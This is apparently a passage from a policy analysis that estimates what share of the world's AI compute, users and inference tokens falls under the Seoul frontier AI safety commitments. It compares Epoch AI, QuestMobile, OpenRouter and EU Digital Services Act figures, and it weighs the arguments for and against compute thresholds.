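Research and training compute is the closest match to the Seoul commitments, which cover risks during development as well as at release. Nobody publishes a world total for it, so the only developer figures an analyst can compare with a world total are those for all the compute a developer uses.

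### The five largest users

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five developers had at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents. This unit compares a chip's peak speed on 8-bit arithmetic with that of an Nvidia H100, so Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3. It measures how fast a fleet of chips could calculate, not the total calculation a training run took, which is measured in FLOP.

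| Developer | Median estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |
| Sum of medians | 6,127,000 | |

All five have signed, counting Google DeepMind under Google and assuming that xAI's signature still holds after SpaceX absorbed the company. All five have also published a safety framework, so the stricter test of membership gives the same total.

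The world total is less certain. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts chips sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. New chips take time to install, so about 16 million were running if installation took three months, and about 12 million if it took six.

| World total | Basis | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million | All chips sold | 31% |
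| 16 million | In operation, one-quarter delay | 38% |
| 12 million | In operation, two-quarter delay | 51% |

The middle figure is the best supported. The 31% compares chips in use with a total that includes some chips not yet installed. The 51% assumes a two-quarter delay, which would shrink Google's and Meta's fleets as well as the world's, but Epoch's medians for those two companies already assume a delay of about one quarter. Adjusting for this gives the five about 5.6 million H100-equivalents and a share nearer 47%. CoreWeave, a cloud company, reported installation times of about three months in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of the year, which also supports a short delay.

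The 38% figure depends on estimates for five developers. If the errors in those estimates were independent, combining their ranges would give roughly 5.2 to 7.5 million H100-equivalents, or 33% to 47% of 16 million. The true uncertainty is wider because some of the estimates share assumptions. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) calls its range for Meta's split between frontier AI and everything else "pretty rough".

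Signatories account for at least 38% of compute, since that figure leaves out fifteen other signatories. Amazon and Microsoft develop their own models, and Epoch does not know how much compute they use to do so. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, which could add up to a quarter to OpenAI's total and raise the 38% to 41%. Assigning that compute to Microsoft rather than OpenAI would not change the signatories' share, because both companies have signed.

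The share covered by commitments will probably rise even if nobody else signs. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world total tripled. Epoch calculates that if two companies with 20% of the total kept growing at that pace, they would reach 40% in about two and a half years.

### Who owns the chips

Counting compute by who owns it gives a very different result. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Oracle has not signed the Seoul commitments, and its share of Nvidia's sales suggests that it holds 4% or 5% of the total. If we exclude Oracle and add the roughly 3% in xAI's own data centres, signatories own somewhere near 70%.

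The share of compute that signatories own does not measure how much AI development the commitments cover. Google promised to manage the risks of its own frontier models, but made no promise about what customers train on chips rented from Google Cloud. A non-signatory's training run on those chips would count toward Google's ownership share but fall outside every commitment. Ownership can also understate coverage, as when Oracle, a non-signatory, supplies chips to OpenAI. In 2026, xAI agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic. That moved the compute from one user to another without changing the ownership figures.

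Ownership of compute matters for enforcement. If governments wanted cloud companies to check what their largest customers were training, five companies could cover most of the world's compute supply.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Chinese companies together own just over 5% of the world's AI computing power. The figure leaves out smuggled chips and the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch cites one estimate that more than 100,000 Nvidia chips were smuggled into China in 2024, which would be about half a percent of the world total. Renting abroad could add more than smuggling, but Epoch has no figure for it.

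Any compute denominator makes the gap in Chinese participation look small, because all the companies in China together own about a twentieth of the chips. That share includes the three Chinese signatories as well as ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek and Moonshot, which have not signed. Yet three of those five non-signatories were within a year of the leader on a capability ranking.

### What the rest of the compute does

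If the five developers use 38%, the remaining 62% is nearly 10 million H100-equivalents. Epoch does not attempt a full breakdown of how this compute is used, but it names the likely uses, and the case for including them in the denominator differs considerably from one use to another.

The case for including recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see, in the denominator is the weakest. Meta's are large models with the same basic architecture as chatbots, and they may use about half of its chips. But they are not general-purpose models, which are the only models the Seoul commitments cover. Under Epoch's central assumptions, recommenders and other internal uses outside frontier AI took about 0.8 million H100-equivalents at Meta and 0.7 million at Google. Leaving them out raises the share of the five from 38% to about 42%.

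Cloud customers are harder to classify because "cloud" describes who pays for the chips, not what the chips are used for. A bank that trains a fraud detector does not belong in a denominator for frontier safety, but a start-up that trains a language model might. Some cloud customers are already in the numerator, such as Anthropic, which rents from Google and Amazon. An analyst would need records of what each customer runs, which cloud companies don't publish.

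Smaller developers of general-purpose models clearly belong in the denominator, at least those whose models come close to the frontier, but they would hardly change the result. At $2 per chip-hour, MiniMax's $141 million of research and development compute would pay for about 8,000 H100s running all year, and Zhipu's $216 million for about 12,000. Together, that is about 0.1% of the compute in operation. Non-signatories of similar size would affect the result just as little, however capable their models. This seems to me the most serious weakness of the measure for judging voluntary commitments.

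Inference that other people run on open-weight models doesn't belong in a measure of training compute, but a measure of all compute has to include it in the denominator, because the numerator includes the chips that OpenAI and the other signatories use to serve their own users. It is harder to decide whether a copy of Zhipu's GLM running on someone else's server counts as covered, since Zhipu signed but cannot monitor that copy.

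Image, video, biology and robotics models take up some of the remainder. Most are too specialised for the Seoul definition.

### The dispute over thresholds

Heim and Koessler defend training compute as a first filter. Under their scheme, a developer whose model exceeds a compute threshold must notify the government and test the model, and the results determine which safeguards it needs. They accept that compute is a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk, but argue that better proxies, such as capability tests and risk estimates, are harder to obtain and come too late to decide which developers to examine.

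Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that such thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". No government has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over another number. Small models also regularly beat much larger ones, because better data and training methods can substitute for size. Aya 23 8B, for example, easily outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. Hooker proposes thresholds that adjust to each year's models and use an index of several measures instead of compute alone. She led the research lab of Cohere, a Seoul signatory, and Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* makes a similar case to policymakers.

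Both sides agree that the proxy is imperfect, so much of their disagreement is about how much harm its errors do. If a harmless model is above the threshold, its developer has to do some unneeded testing and paperwork. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that this burden is negligible for light duties such as registration, and that compute and cost thresholds may be the only workable option until governments can evaluate risks well themselves. It is worse if a dangerous model is below the threshold, because nobody examines it. Hooker's examples of small, strong models concern this second error, which keeping the duties light does not fix.

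Heim and Koessler's argument for using compute as a filter, even if it is right, supports counting the models above a compute threshold much better than it supports adding up their FLOP. A filter only has to separate the models worth examining from the rest. A sum of FLOP treats Grok-3 as 46 times as important as Inflection-2, and nobody in this debate claims that it is 46 times as dangerous. Capability tends to rise with the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase in compute adds a similar amount of capability. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) accordingly suggests approximating capability with a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute. If each of the 25 models on Epoch's list were weighted by the logarithm of its training FLOP, the weights would range only from 25.0 to 26.7. Coverage would then be 88%, the same as in a plain count of models,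 instead of the 96% found by summing FLOP.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating companies rather than models. As an illustration, it suggests covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. One reason it gives is that training compute is getting harder to define. It is unclear whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic training data or the compute spent on a failed run that had to be restarted. If a model keeps learning after release, it is also unclear whether all its use counts as training. The paper also points to risks that don't depend on a model's properties, such as the theft of a company's algorithms or sabotage by an employee.

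A company could try to split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already deal with this, and that evasion would be obvious with so few companies at the frontier. They admit that they have no very good answer to the objection that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies with small budgets. OpenAI's spending on research compute alone in 2024 was five times their illustrative threshold of $1 billion. MiniMax and Zhipu, which both signed at Seoul, would probably fall below it even with salaries added, and so be left out along with any non-signatories of their size.

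Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a mixture of the two approaches, in which the rules cover a whole company if it trains one model above 10^26 FLOP. A coverage figure based on this mixture would use a compute threshold to select developers and then count them.

### What a FLOP count misses

When Heim and Koessler wrote, it was reasonable to count only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, because later stages usually added only about 1%. Reinforcement learning has since increased that share. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite estimates from 2025 that later stages took 10% to 20% of training compute, with many observers expecting more. Reinforcement learning also complicates hardware-based estimates, because a chip performs fewer FLOP per hour than in pretraining. Denain and Wu assume that chips run at 15% to 35% of peak speed during pretraining and much less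 during reinforcement learning.

Caputo (2025) reported growing evidence that the pretraining era was ending, with serious consequences for rules built on it. As a claim about scale, that now looks too strong, since Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. It holds up better as a warning about interpreting total training compute, because two models with the same total FLOP may differ greatly in how much of it went to pretraining on text and how much to training on tasks.

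Inference compute, which is spent after training, can also make a model more capable by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed the legal thresholds and found that none attaches any duty to inference. It suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10^24 in one that samples and reasons repeatedly. However, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that performance levels off, and that a model at GPT-4's level might be unable to make good use of 100,000 times the inference compute. It also explains that adding inference to a threshold is difficult because whether a model crossed the line would depend on how someone used it. A coverage figure that counted inference would have the same problem, since a developer's weight would change with its customers' settings.

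Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, further weakens the link between compute and capability. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that distillation and the reuse of existing models could keep capable systems below the legal thresholds. Anthropic has said that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for distillation. The compute that produced those answers counts toward Anthropic's total, but some of the resulting capability ends up in MiniMax's models. MiniMax is a signatory, but when a non-signatory does the same, its capability grows while compute coverage hardly changes.

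The savings from copying are easy to exaggerate. Epoch AI points out that MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has evidently not eliminated their need to do research.

All these corrections require data that developers increasingly keep to themselves. On Epoch's list of 33 large models, only nine have a high-precision estimate, and none of those is from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* says that companies may not even track the exact figure. Company-wide data is easier to find. OpenAI has disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centres, and MiniMax and Zhipu had to report their research compute spending before they could sell shares. An analyst who uses compute at all will get a more reliable figure from companies' total use than from individual training runs, even though the legal thresholds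 apply to the runs.

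## Counting users

Counting users weights each developer by how many people use its products, regardless of how much compute its models need. This gives far more weight to ByteDance's chatbot Doubao, which has more than 400 million users, than counting compute does. Chinese companies together own only about a twentieth of the world's AI chips, so Doubao barely affects a compute total.

Signatories have very roughly 70% to 85% of the users of the main AI services, based on the latest figures. The range is wide mainly because companies define "user" differently.

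### What companies mean by a user

The usual unit is the active user, someone who opens a service at least once in a day, a week or a month. The choice of period matters most for services that people open rarely. If 100 people each open an app on one random day of a 30-day month, the app has 100 monthly users, about 23 weekly users and about three daily users. If they all open it every day, all three counts are 100. OpenAI reports weekly users and Google reports monthly ones. Google's results include no daily figure (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*), so an outsider cannot compare the two companies on the same basis.

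Other counts are narrower. In December 2026, OpenAI said that more than 100 million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users were paying, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. Counting only paying users would cut ChatGPT's total by a factor of about 12 and give a free service a total of zero. A count may also omit business customers. The usage data in OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) cover only individual plans. Some companies report accounts, which include those of people who signed up and never came back. In October, Meta's chief executive said that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, the company's new AI agent (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*).

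Many people also use AI inside a product they opened for another reason. Google said in July 2025 that its AI summaries in search had over 2 billion monthly users, few of whom had meant to use a language model. 界面新闻's *QuestMobile：AI办公月活规模近2亿，千问办公多端月活第一* (2026) reports that AI office tools in China had 193 million monthly users across phones and computers in October 2026, up 84% since July. The three tools it names belong to Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, none of which has signed the commitments.

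Research firms can report very different user counts for the same product. QuestMobile, which tracks app use in China, put Doubao at 382 million monthly users in May 2026 and found that it gained almost 14 million in June, according to TechNode's *QuestMobile* (2026). That makes about 396 million in June. *AI App半年考* (杜 and 罗, 2026) gives a figure of 528 million for the same month from another firm, Xsignal, which adds web use to app use. The 132 million difference is about the size of DeepSeek's entire audience on QuestMobile's figures.

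Adding up published user counts also counts some people more than once. Finet, a Hong Kong financial news site, relayed a total of 3.77 billion monthly users for the 100 largest AI apps in September, apparently of 2025. Of these, 41.9%, or 1.58 billion, were in China. That is more than the about 1.27 billion mobile internet users China had at the time, based on the QuestMobile figures in 观点新媒体's *QuestMobile报告称AI应用入口大战接近尾声 豆包DeepSeek月人均使用超65次* (2026).

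### Nine services

The table lists the most recent usable figure for each of nine services. The three oldest figures come from the companies themselves. Mark Zuckerberg gave Meta AI's to shareholders, Microsoft gave Copilot's with its quarterly results, and xAI gave Grok's when it announced a funding round.

| Service | Developer | Signed | Users | What the figure counts | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
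| ChatGPT | OpenAI | yes | over 1.2 billion | weekly active users | December 2026 |
| Gemini app | Google | yes | over 1 billion | monthly active users | October 2026 |
| Meta AI | Meta | yes | 1 billion | monthly users across Meta's apps | May 2025 |
| Copilot | Microsoft | yes | over 150 million | monthly users of all Microsoft's own Copilots | October 2025 |
| Grok | xAI | yes | about 600 million | monthly users of Grok and the social network X together | January 2026 |
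| Claude | Anthropic | yes | no comparable figure | | |
| Doubao | ByteDance | no | 419 million | users in China, with duplicates removed | September 2026 |
| Qwen | Alibaba | no | 167 million | monthly active users of the app in China | May 2026 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | no | 130 million | monthly active users of the app in China | May 2026 |

A user count more than a year old may be badly out of date. In an interview reported in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026), OpenAI's Adam Fry said that ChatGPT had grown from 1 billion to 1.2 billion users in two months. The Grok figure is unusable because it includes everyone who only reads posts on X.

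A first estimate can therefore use just the five services with figures from May 2026 or later. The signatories' total is 1.2 + 1.0 = 2.2 billion, and the non-signatories' total is 419 + 167 + 130 = 716 million. Coverage is 2.2 / 2.916, or 75%. The next table shows how much other defensible choices change this result.

| Choice | Coverage |
|---|---|
| The five recent figures | 75% |
| The same, if ChatGPT has 20% more monthly users than weekly ones | 77% |
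| Add Meta AI and Copilot at their old figures | 82% |
| The same, but count everyone who uses Meta's apps | 89% |
| The five, with Xsignal's counts for Doubao and Qwen, plus Quark | 68% |

The 20% in the second row is an assumption, but it shows that mixing weekly and monthly counts matters less here than one might expect. The fourth row uses the 3.64 billion people who open Facebook, Messenger, Instagram or WhatsApp on an average day. This is too generous, because it counts people who see a Meta AI button but don't use it. Quark, in the last row, is a second Alibaba app, for search and study. Xsignal puts it at about 200 million users, the same as Qwen. Without the fourth row, the range is 68% to 82%. Counting only signatories that have published a safety framework gives the same results, since OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft have all published one.

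Coverage also depends on which month is counted. Alibaba gave out cash gifts around Chinese New Year to attract users, and Xsignal's count for Qwen rose from 72 million in January to 322 million in February before falling below 200 million. Using Qwen's February figure and leaving the other four services unchanged would lower coverage from 75% to 72%, partly because of people who opened the app only once to get the money.

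### People who use several services

Suppose that an industry has 100 users. Seventy of them use a covered service and 50 use an uncovered one, so 20 must use both. That leaves 50 who use only covered services and 30 who use only uncovered ones. Coverage depends on what happens to the 20:

- If any covered use is enough, coverage is 70 out of 100, or 70%.
- If all of a person's use must be covered, it is 50 out of 100, or 50%.
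- If the analyst counts accounts, there are 70 + 50 = 120 of them and 70 are covered, which gives 58%.

Published figures usually allow only the third calculation, because companies report their own users and cannot see which other companies' products those people use. With 70 covered and 50 uncovered accounts, the number of people could be as low as 70, if everyone with an uncovered account also had a covered one, or as high as 120, if nobody had both. The share of people who use any covered product is then between 58% and 100%, and the share who use only covered products is between 29% and 58%. Account coverage is always the minimum for the first share and the maximum for the second, provided that duplicates within each group of accounts have been removed.

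The better definition depends on the concern. Counting everyone who uses any covered service is enough to show how many people have at least one tool whose developer has promised to check it for severe risks. For deliberate misuse, it is better to count only people who use covered services exclusively. Someone who uses both kinds of service and wants help with a weapon can turn to whichever one provides it, so the other developer's promise does little good.

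Counting people more than once within one side is a separate problem. In its panel data for May, QuestMobile's figures for Doubao, Qwen and DeepSeek add up to 679 million users, but it counted only 499 million users of all standalone AI apps in China. At least 180 million of the 679 million are therefore repeats. At least 90 million people, or 18% of the 499 million, must have used more than one of the three apps, and at least 180 million if nobody used all three. All three apps are outside the commitments, so this overlap inflates the uncovered count but doesn't mix covered and uncovered users.

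ChatGPT and Gemini must share many users as well, which inflates the covered side. A rough count of people can allow for both overlaps. OpenAI and Google do not offer their chatbots in mainland China, so treating the two groups as separate is a fair approximation, with about 500 million people on the uncovered side. If everyone who uses Gemini, Meta AI or Copilot also uses ChatGPT, the covered side has 1.2 billion people, and coverage is 1.2 / 1.7, or 71%. If the four services share no users, the covered side has 3.35 billion people, and coverage is 87%. Coverage is probably nearer 71%, since people who try one chatbot tend to try others. Including DeepSeek's users outside China, whom QuestMobile's count leaves out, would lower coverage further, at least on the exclusive-use test.

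### Two markets

Even with a world average of 75%, hardly any user has a three-in-four chance of being covered, because coverage is near zero in China and probably above 90% in most other places.

In May, 499 million people in China used a standalone AI app, and 382 million of them (77%) used Doubao, whose developer has not signed. At most 23% could therefore have used only signatories' apps. The true share must be far smaller, because it would reach 23% only if none of the people who didn't use Doubao used Qwen, DeepSeek or Tencent's Yuanbao, whose developers have not signed either. Zhipu and MiniMax have signed and serve Chinese consumers, but neither is in QuestMobile's top tier. No Chinese signatory passes the stricter test, so coverage by Chinese developers on that test is zero.

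The United States is close to the opposite case. Comscore, which measures online audiences, found that ChatGPT received 50% of American prompts to seven AI assistants in June 2026 and Gemini 30%, according to Rijo. In January the shares were 70% and 17%. These figures count prompts rather than people, but by that measure the commitments covered at least 80% of prompts in both months, without counting any other signatory's assistant among the seven.

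A world average over two markets like these can change even if coverage stays the same in both. Suppose coverage is 5% in China, with 500 million users, and 98% elsewhere, with 1.5 billion. The average is 75%. If the number of Chinese users doubles and nobody changes supplier, the average falls to 61%. Faster growth in China is realistic. The number of users of China's standalone apps grew 85% in the year to May, compared with 54% for Gemini in the year to September, and the Chinese apps had still reached only about 39% of the country's mobile internet users, so they had room to grow.

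The split also shows that ByteDance's signature would raise coverage on this measure more than any other single company's. The five-service figure would rise from 75% to 90%, and the share of app users in China with at least one covered service would go from almost nothing to at least 77%. It would make more sense to report the two markets separately, with the world figure as an extra.

### User counts in EU law

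Several EU laws impose extra duties on the basis of audience size. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk even if its training compute was below the legal threshold. Two of the seven criteria for this decision, listed in Annex XIII, concern users. One is whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU market, which the Act presumes once the developer has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. The other is the number of registered end-users, for which the annex sets no threshold.

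Ten thousand business users is a low bar for a large developer. OpenAI reported more than 9 million paying business users worldwide in February 2026, though these may be individual employees. The Act does not define a business user, so a bank with 20,000 staff on one contract could count as one user or as 20,000. Passing 10,000 settles only the question of reach, and the Commission still has to weigh the other criteria.

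The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and search engines, relies much more heavily on user numbers. A service with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, can be designated as very large. It must then assess and reduce the risks it creates for minors, elections, public security and other interests. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine and gave it until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. ChatGPT is the first generative AI service in this tier, which now has 28 services, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*.

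The designation decision relied on the 159.1 million monthly users that OpenAI had declared for ChatGPT's search function. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that these are "only a slice" of ChatGPT's European audience, because the chatbot often answers without searching the web. They compare ChatGPT to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not for its messaging. It is still undecided whether the chat function will be designated in its own right.

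By the six months to 30 September, the figure had risen to 185.6 million, more than four times the threshold. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* warns against using it for any purpose except compliance with that law. The warning is fair, because a European coverage figure built on it would leave out everyone who only chats. Adding it to other services' declarations would again count some people more than once, as in the 262.9 million that PPC Land (2026) gives as the combined reach of ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox.

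### Exposure and its limits

The case for counting users is that it tracks how many people a technology affects, so it suits the harms covered by the Digital Services Act. If a chatbot gives bad advice to distressed teenagers or misleads voters, the damage grows with the audience, even if the model is a year behind the best. Doubao may reach more people than any other chatbot outside the commitments, yet a measure based on frontier models or chips can miss it almost entirely.

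The Seoul commitments, however, are about severe risks, such as help with a biological weapon, whose victims need not be users. Counting users also gives each one the same weight, even though one malicious user can do more harm than millions of ordinary ones.

Users also differ greatly in how much AI they use. The average Doubao user spent 132.5 minutes in the app in September. A company that runs hundreds of agents around the clock through one account may also count as one user, or as none if it connects through an API instead of an app. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic used about two-thirds as much computing power as OpenAI at the end of 2025. Its consumer audience was much smaller, so a user count would give Anthropic only a small fraction of OpenAI's weight.

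Most users may not have the developer's best model, either. Since 9 October, free accounts in the Gemini app have had only Flash-Lite, a small model. Google limits the more capable Gemini 4 Argon to paying subscribers, whose number it does not publish. Gemini 4 Carbon, near the top of the capability rankings, went first to a group of trusted cyber defenders. Read strictly, the Seoul text covers only frontier models, so most of Gemini's billion users might not belong in the numerator. Removing all of Gemini's users from the numerator but keeping them in the denominator would cut coverage from 75% to 41%. Releasing a dangerous new model to a few hundred organisations would barely change a user count.

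User counts miss many people who use open-weight models, and better reporting could not fix this. Once someone has downloaded a Qwen or DeepSeek model, the developer has no way to know how many people use it. A start-up could build a product on one and serve a million customers without adding to Alibaba's or DeepSeek's total. Downloads are a poor substitute, because one copy may serve nobody or a whole company, and automated systems often download the same files repeatedly. Counting "registered" users, as in Annex XIII, has the same weakness as other user counts, since a person who runs a downloaded model need not register with anyone. Some of the missing users are covered, because Zhipu and Meta have released open-weight models too. But many of the strongest ones come from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, which are not covered, so the published counts probably overstate coverage by an amount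 nobody can measure.

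## Counting inference tokens

Counting tokens, unlike counting users, gives heavy users more weight than occasional ones. Developers usually charge by the token when they sell access to their models, so they have the data, though few publish it.

Signatories account for somewhere between 46% and 73% of tokens worldwide, and that range depends on a rough estimate of the total. The best public data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes software developers' requests to models from many companies. In early December 2026, signatories accounted for 29% of the tokens in its weekly top ten. In late November, they received roughly three-quarters of the money spent there.

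### What a token count includes

A model processes input tokens and generates output tokens. Developers use different tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens, so the same page can be 500 tokens for one model and 600 for another. Models also differ in how much text they generate, as OpenRouter warns readers of its rankings.

Output usually includes reasoning tokens, which a model generates while working through a problem and the user may never see. Two models can give the same one-line answer, one after 50 reasoning tokens and the other after 5,000. Input often includes cached tokens, which represent text the model has recently processed and can process again with less computation because the host kept the intermediate results. Images and video also count as tokens.

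Agents inflate the count most. An agent works through a task in many steps and usually rereads the whole record at each one. If the record starts at *a* tokens and each step adds *b*, then *n* steps take

input tokens = n·a + b·n(n − 1)/2

Suppose an agent starts with a record of 5,000 tokens, adds 1,000 at each step, and rereads the whole record each time. Over 20 steps it reads 290,000 tokens, although the record never exceeds 25,000. Over 40 steps it reads 980,000. Most of this text is cached, but a plain token count includes it at full weight.

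OpenRouter's traffic shows the effect. Weekly requests rose from about 1.1 billion to 8.16 billion in the year to early December, according to 央广网's *中国大模型调用量连续32周霸榜，DeepSeek拿下两项第一* (2026). Weekly tokens rose much faster, from 6.18 trillion to 235 trillion, so the average request grew from about 5,600 tokens to 28,800. The earlier average is consistent with *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2026), a study of 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens in which the average request had about 6,000 input tokens and 800 output tokens.

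### What companies and governments disclose

China's National Data Administration put the country's use at 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026 (Gordon, 2026, *Blazing hot IPOs, an AI agent craze*). ByteDance's cloud arm, Volcano Engine, said on 2 April that its Doubao model had passed 120 trillion a day (Cheng, 2026, *ByteDance-backed Volcano Engine says Doubao model hits 120t daily tokens*). Rijo reports that Google's interfaces for outside developers were processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October, and Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives 1.2 billion a second for all of Google's platforms.

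*State of AI*, by the venture capital firm a16z, gives an average of 8.6 trillion tokens a day for OpenAI's API in October 2025. CnTechPost's *ByteDance daily token usage tops 100 trillion as AI race heats up* (2026) cites a Chinese media report that OpenAI, Google and ByteDance had each passed 100 trillion a day by March.

| Whose tokens | Per day | Scope | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 140 trillion | national total | March 2026 |
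| ByteDance | over 120 trillion | Doubao | April 2026 |
| Google | about 104 trillion | all Google platforms | by May 2026 |
| Google | nearly 46 trillion | interfaces for developers | October 2026 |
| OpenAI | over 100 trillion | unclear, second-hand | March 2026 |
| OpenAI | 8.6 trillion | interface for developers | October 2025 |

Microsoft and Alibaba are missing for want of a current total.

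Adding up the table would not give a world total, because Google's two rows overlap and China's total contains most of ByteDance's tokens. The dates also matter because use grows quickly. Google's developer interfaces handled 16 billion tokens a minute in the first quarter of 2026, half the October rate, so comparing Google in October with China in March would make Google's use look too large relative to China's. OpenAI's two figures, five months apart, differ by a factor of 12, probably more because one leaves out ChatGPT than because use grew.

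The mix of work also differs. Volcano Engine's president, Tan Dai, credited ByteDance's growth to video generation and agents, so a Doubao token may represent quite different work from a token in a search summary. Companies also use some tokens internally. Epoch AI cites a figure of 60 trillion tokens in one month for Meta's 85,000 employees.

### Bounds on the world share

One outside estimate, which Epoch AI takes from the research publication Exponential View, puts all providers together at 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 440 trillion a day. Even without a breakdown by company, this gives limits. Write *S* for the tokens that certainly belong to signatories, *N* for those that certainly do not, and *T* for the total. Then

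S/T ≤ coverage ≤ 1 − N/T

The lower limit assumes that every unidentified token belongs to a non-signatory, and the upper limit assumes that they all belong to signatories. For spring 2026, *S* is about 204 trillion tokens a day (104 trillion for Google and 100 trillion for OpenAI), and *N* is 120 trillion a day (ByteDance).

| Assumed world total per day | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
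| 350 trillion | 58% | 66% |
| 440 trillion | 46% | 73% |
| 880 trillion | 23% | 86% |

The limits move apart as the total grows, because the three companies account for less of it. If the second-hand OpenAI figure is wrong and OpenAI's tokens go into the unidentified remainder, the lower limit for a total of 440 trillion tokens drops to 24%. Counting only signatories with a published safety framework doesn't change the lower limits, since Google and OpenAI have both published one. The upper limits would fall by the share of tokens belonging to signatories that haven't.

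These limits are for the spring. Epoch AI finds that both Google's tokens and the world estimate were growing about tenfold a year, so the shares could have changed a lot by December.

### OpenRouter by tokens

OpenRouter reports tokens for each model, so coverage can be calculated. The table uses OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* for the week ending 7 December 2026.

| Model | Developer | Tokens (trillions) | Signed | Framework published |
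|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | DeepSeek | 77.80 | no | |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 13.00 | no | |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Zhipu AI | 12.60 | yes | no |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 9.82 | yes | yes |
| Hy4 flash | Tencent | 8.55 | no | |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | 7.44 | yes | yes |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 4.98 | no | |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | MiniMax | 4.64 | yes | no |
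| Nemotron 3 Ultra (free) | Nvidia | 4.56 | yes | yes |
| GLM 5.3 | Zhipu AI | 3.72 | yes | no |
| Total | | 147.11 | 42.78 | 21.82 |

Coverage is 42.78 / 147.11, or 29%. Six of the ten models belong to signatories, so coverage is low almost entirely because DeepSeek, which is not a signatory, has 62% of the tokens. On the stricter test, which uses METR's December 2025 list of published frameworks, coverage is 21.82 / 147.11, or 15%. That test excludes Zhipu and MiniMax, which have nearly half of the signatories' tokens. It made little difference to coverage by compute or users.

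The top ten account for only part of OpenRouter's traffic, which totalled 235 trillion tokens in the week to 6 December, a day earlier than the week used for the top ten. Under the same limits as before, signatories have at least 18% and at most about 56% of all OpenRouter tokens.

These figures also change quickly. In late October, the same calculation on the top ten gave 45%, partly because a free version of MiniMax's model was processing 12.6 trillion tokens a week. *DeepSeek刷新纪录！中国大模型周调用量是海外模型9倍* (刘, 2026) reports that the nine most-used models in the week of 1 December 2025 all came from xAI, Anthropic and Google. All three have signed, so coverage of the leading models was 100%. It fell below a third in a year, although no company withdrew its signature.

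Counting requests instead of tokens gives signatories a majority. In the week of 19 October, Google, OpenAI, Zhipu, Anthropic, Mistral and MiniMax received 59% of requests, assuming an unlabeled 20.1% share is Google's. Signatories' share is higher by requests than by tokens because DeepSeek's requests are long. In early December, DeepSeek received 30.6% of requests, while its two leading models accounted for 42.2% of tokens. This implies an average of at least 40,000 tokens per DeepSeek request, compared with at most 24,000 for everyone else.

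### OpenRouter by money

Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026) estimates how much customers spend with each host, the company whose servers run the model. The table gives its estimates for 27 November, along with a price, which is spending divided by tokens.

| Host | Share of tokens | Share of spending | Dollars per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4.9% | 26.4% | 3.99 |
| Anthropic | under 1.7% | 17.0% | over 7 |
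| Google (main cloud) | 3.8% | 14.4% | 3.39 |
| Claude Platform on AWS | 1.7% | 6.5% | 2.69 |
| DeepSeek | 16.7% | 3.9% | 0.16 |
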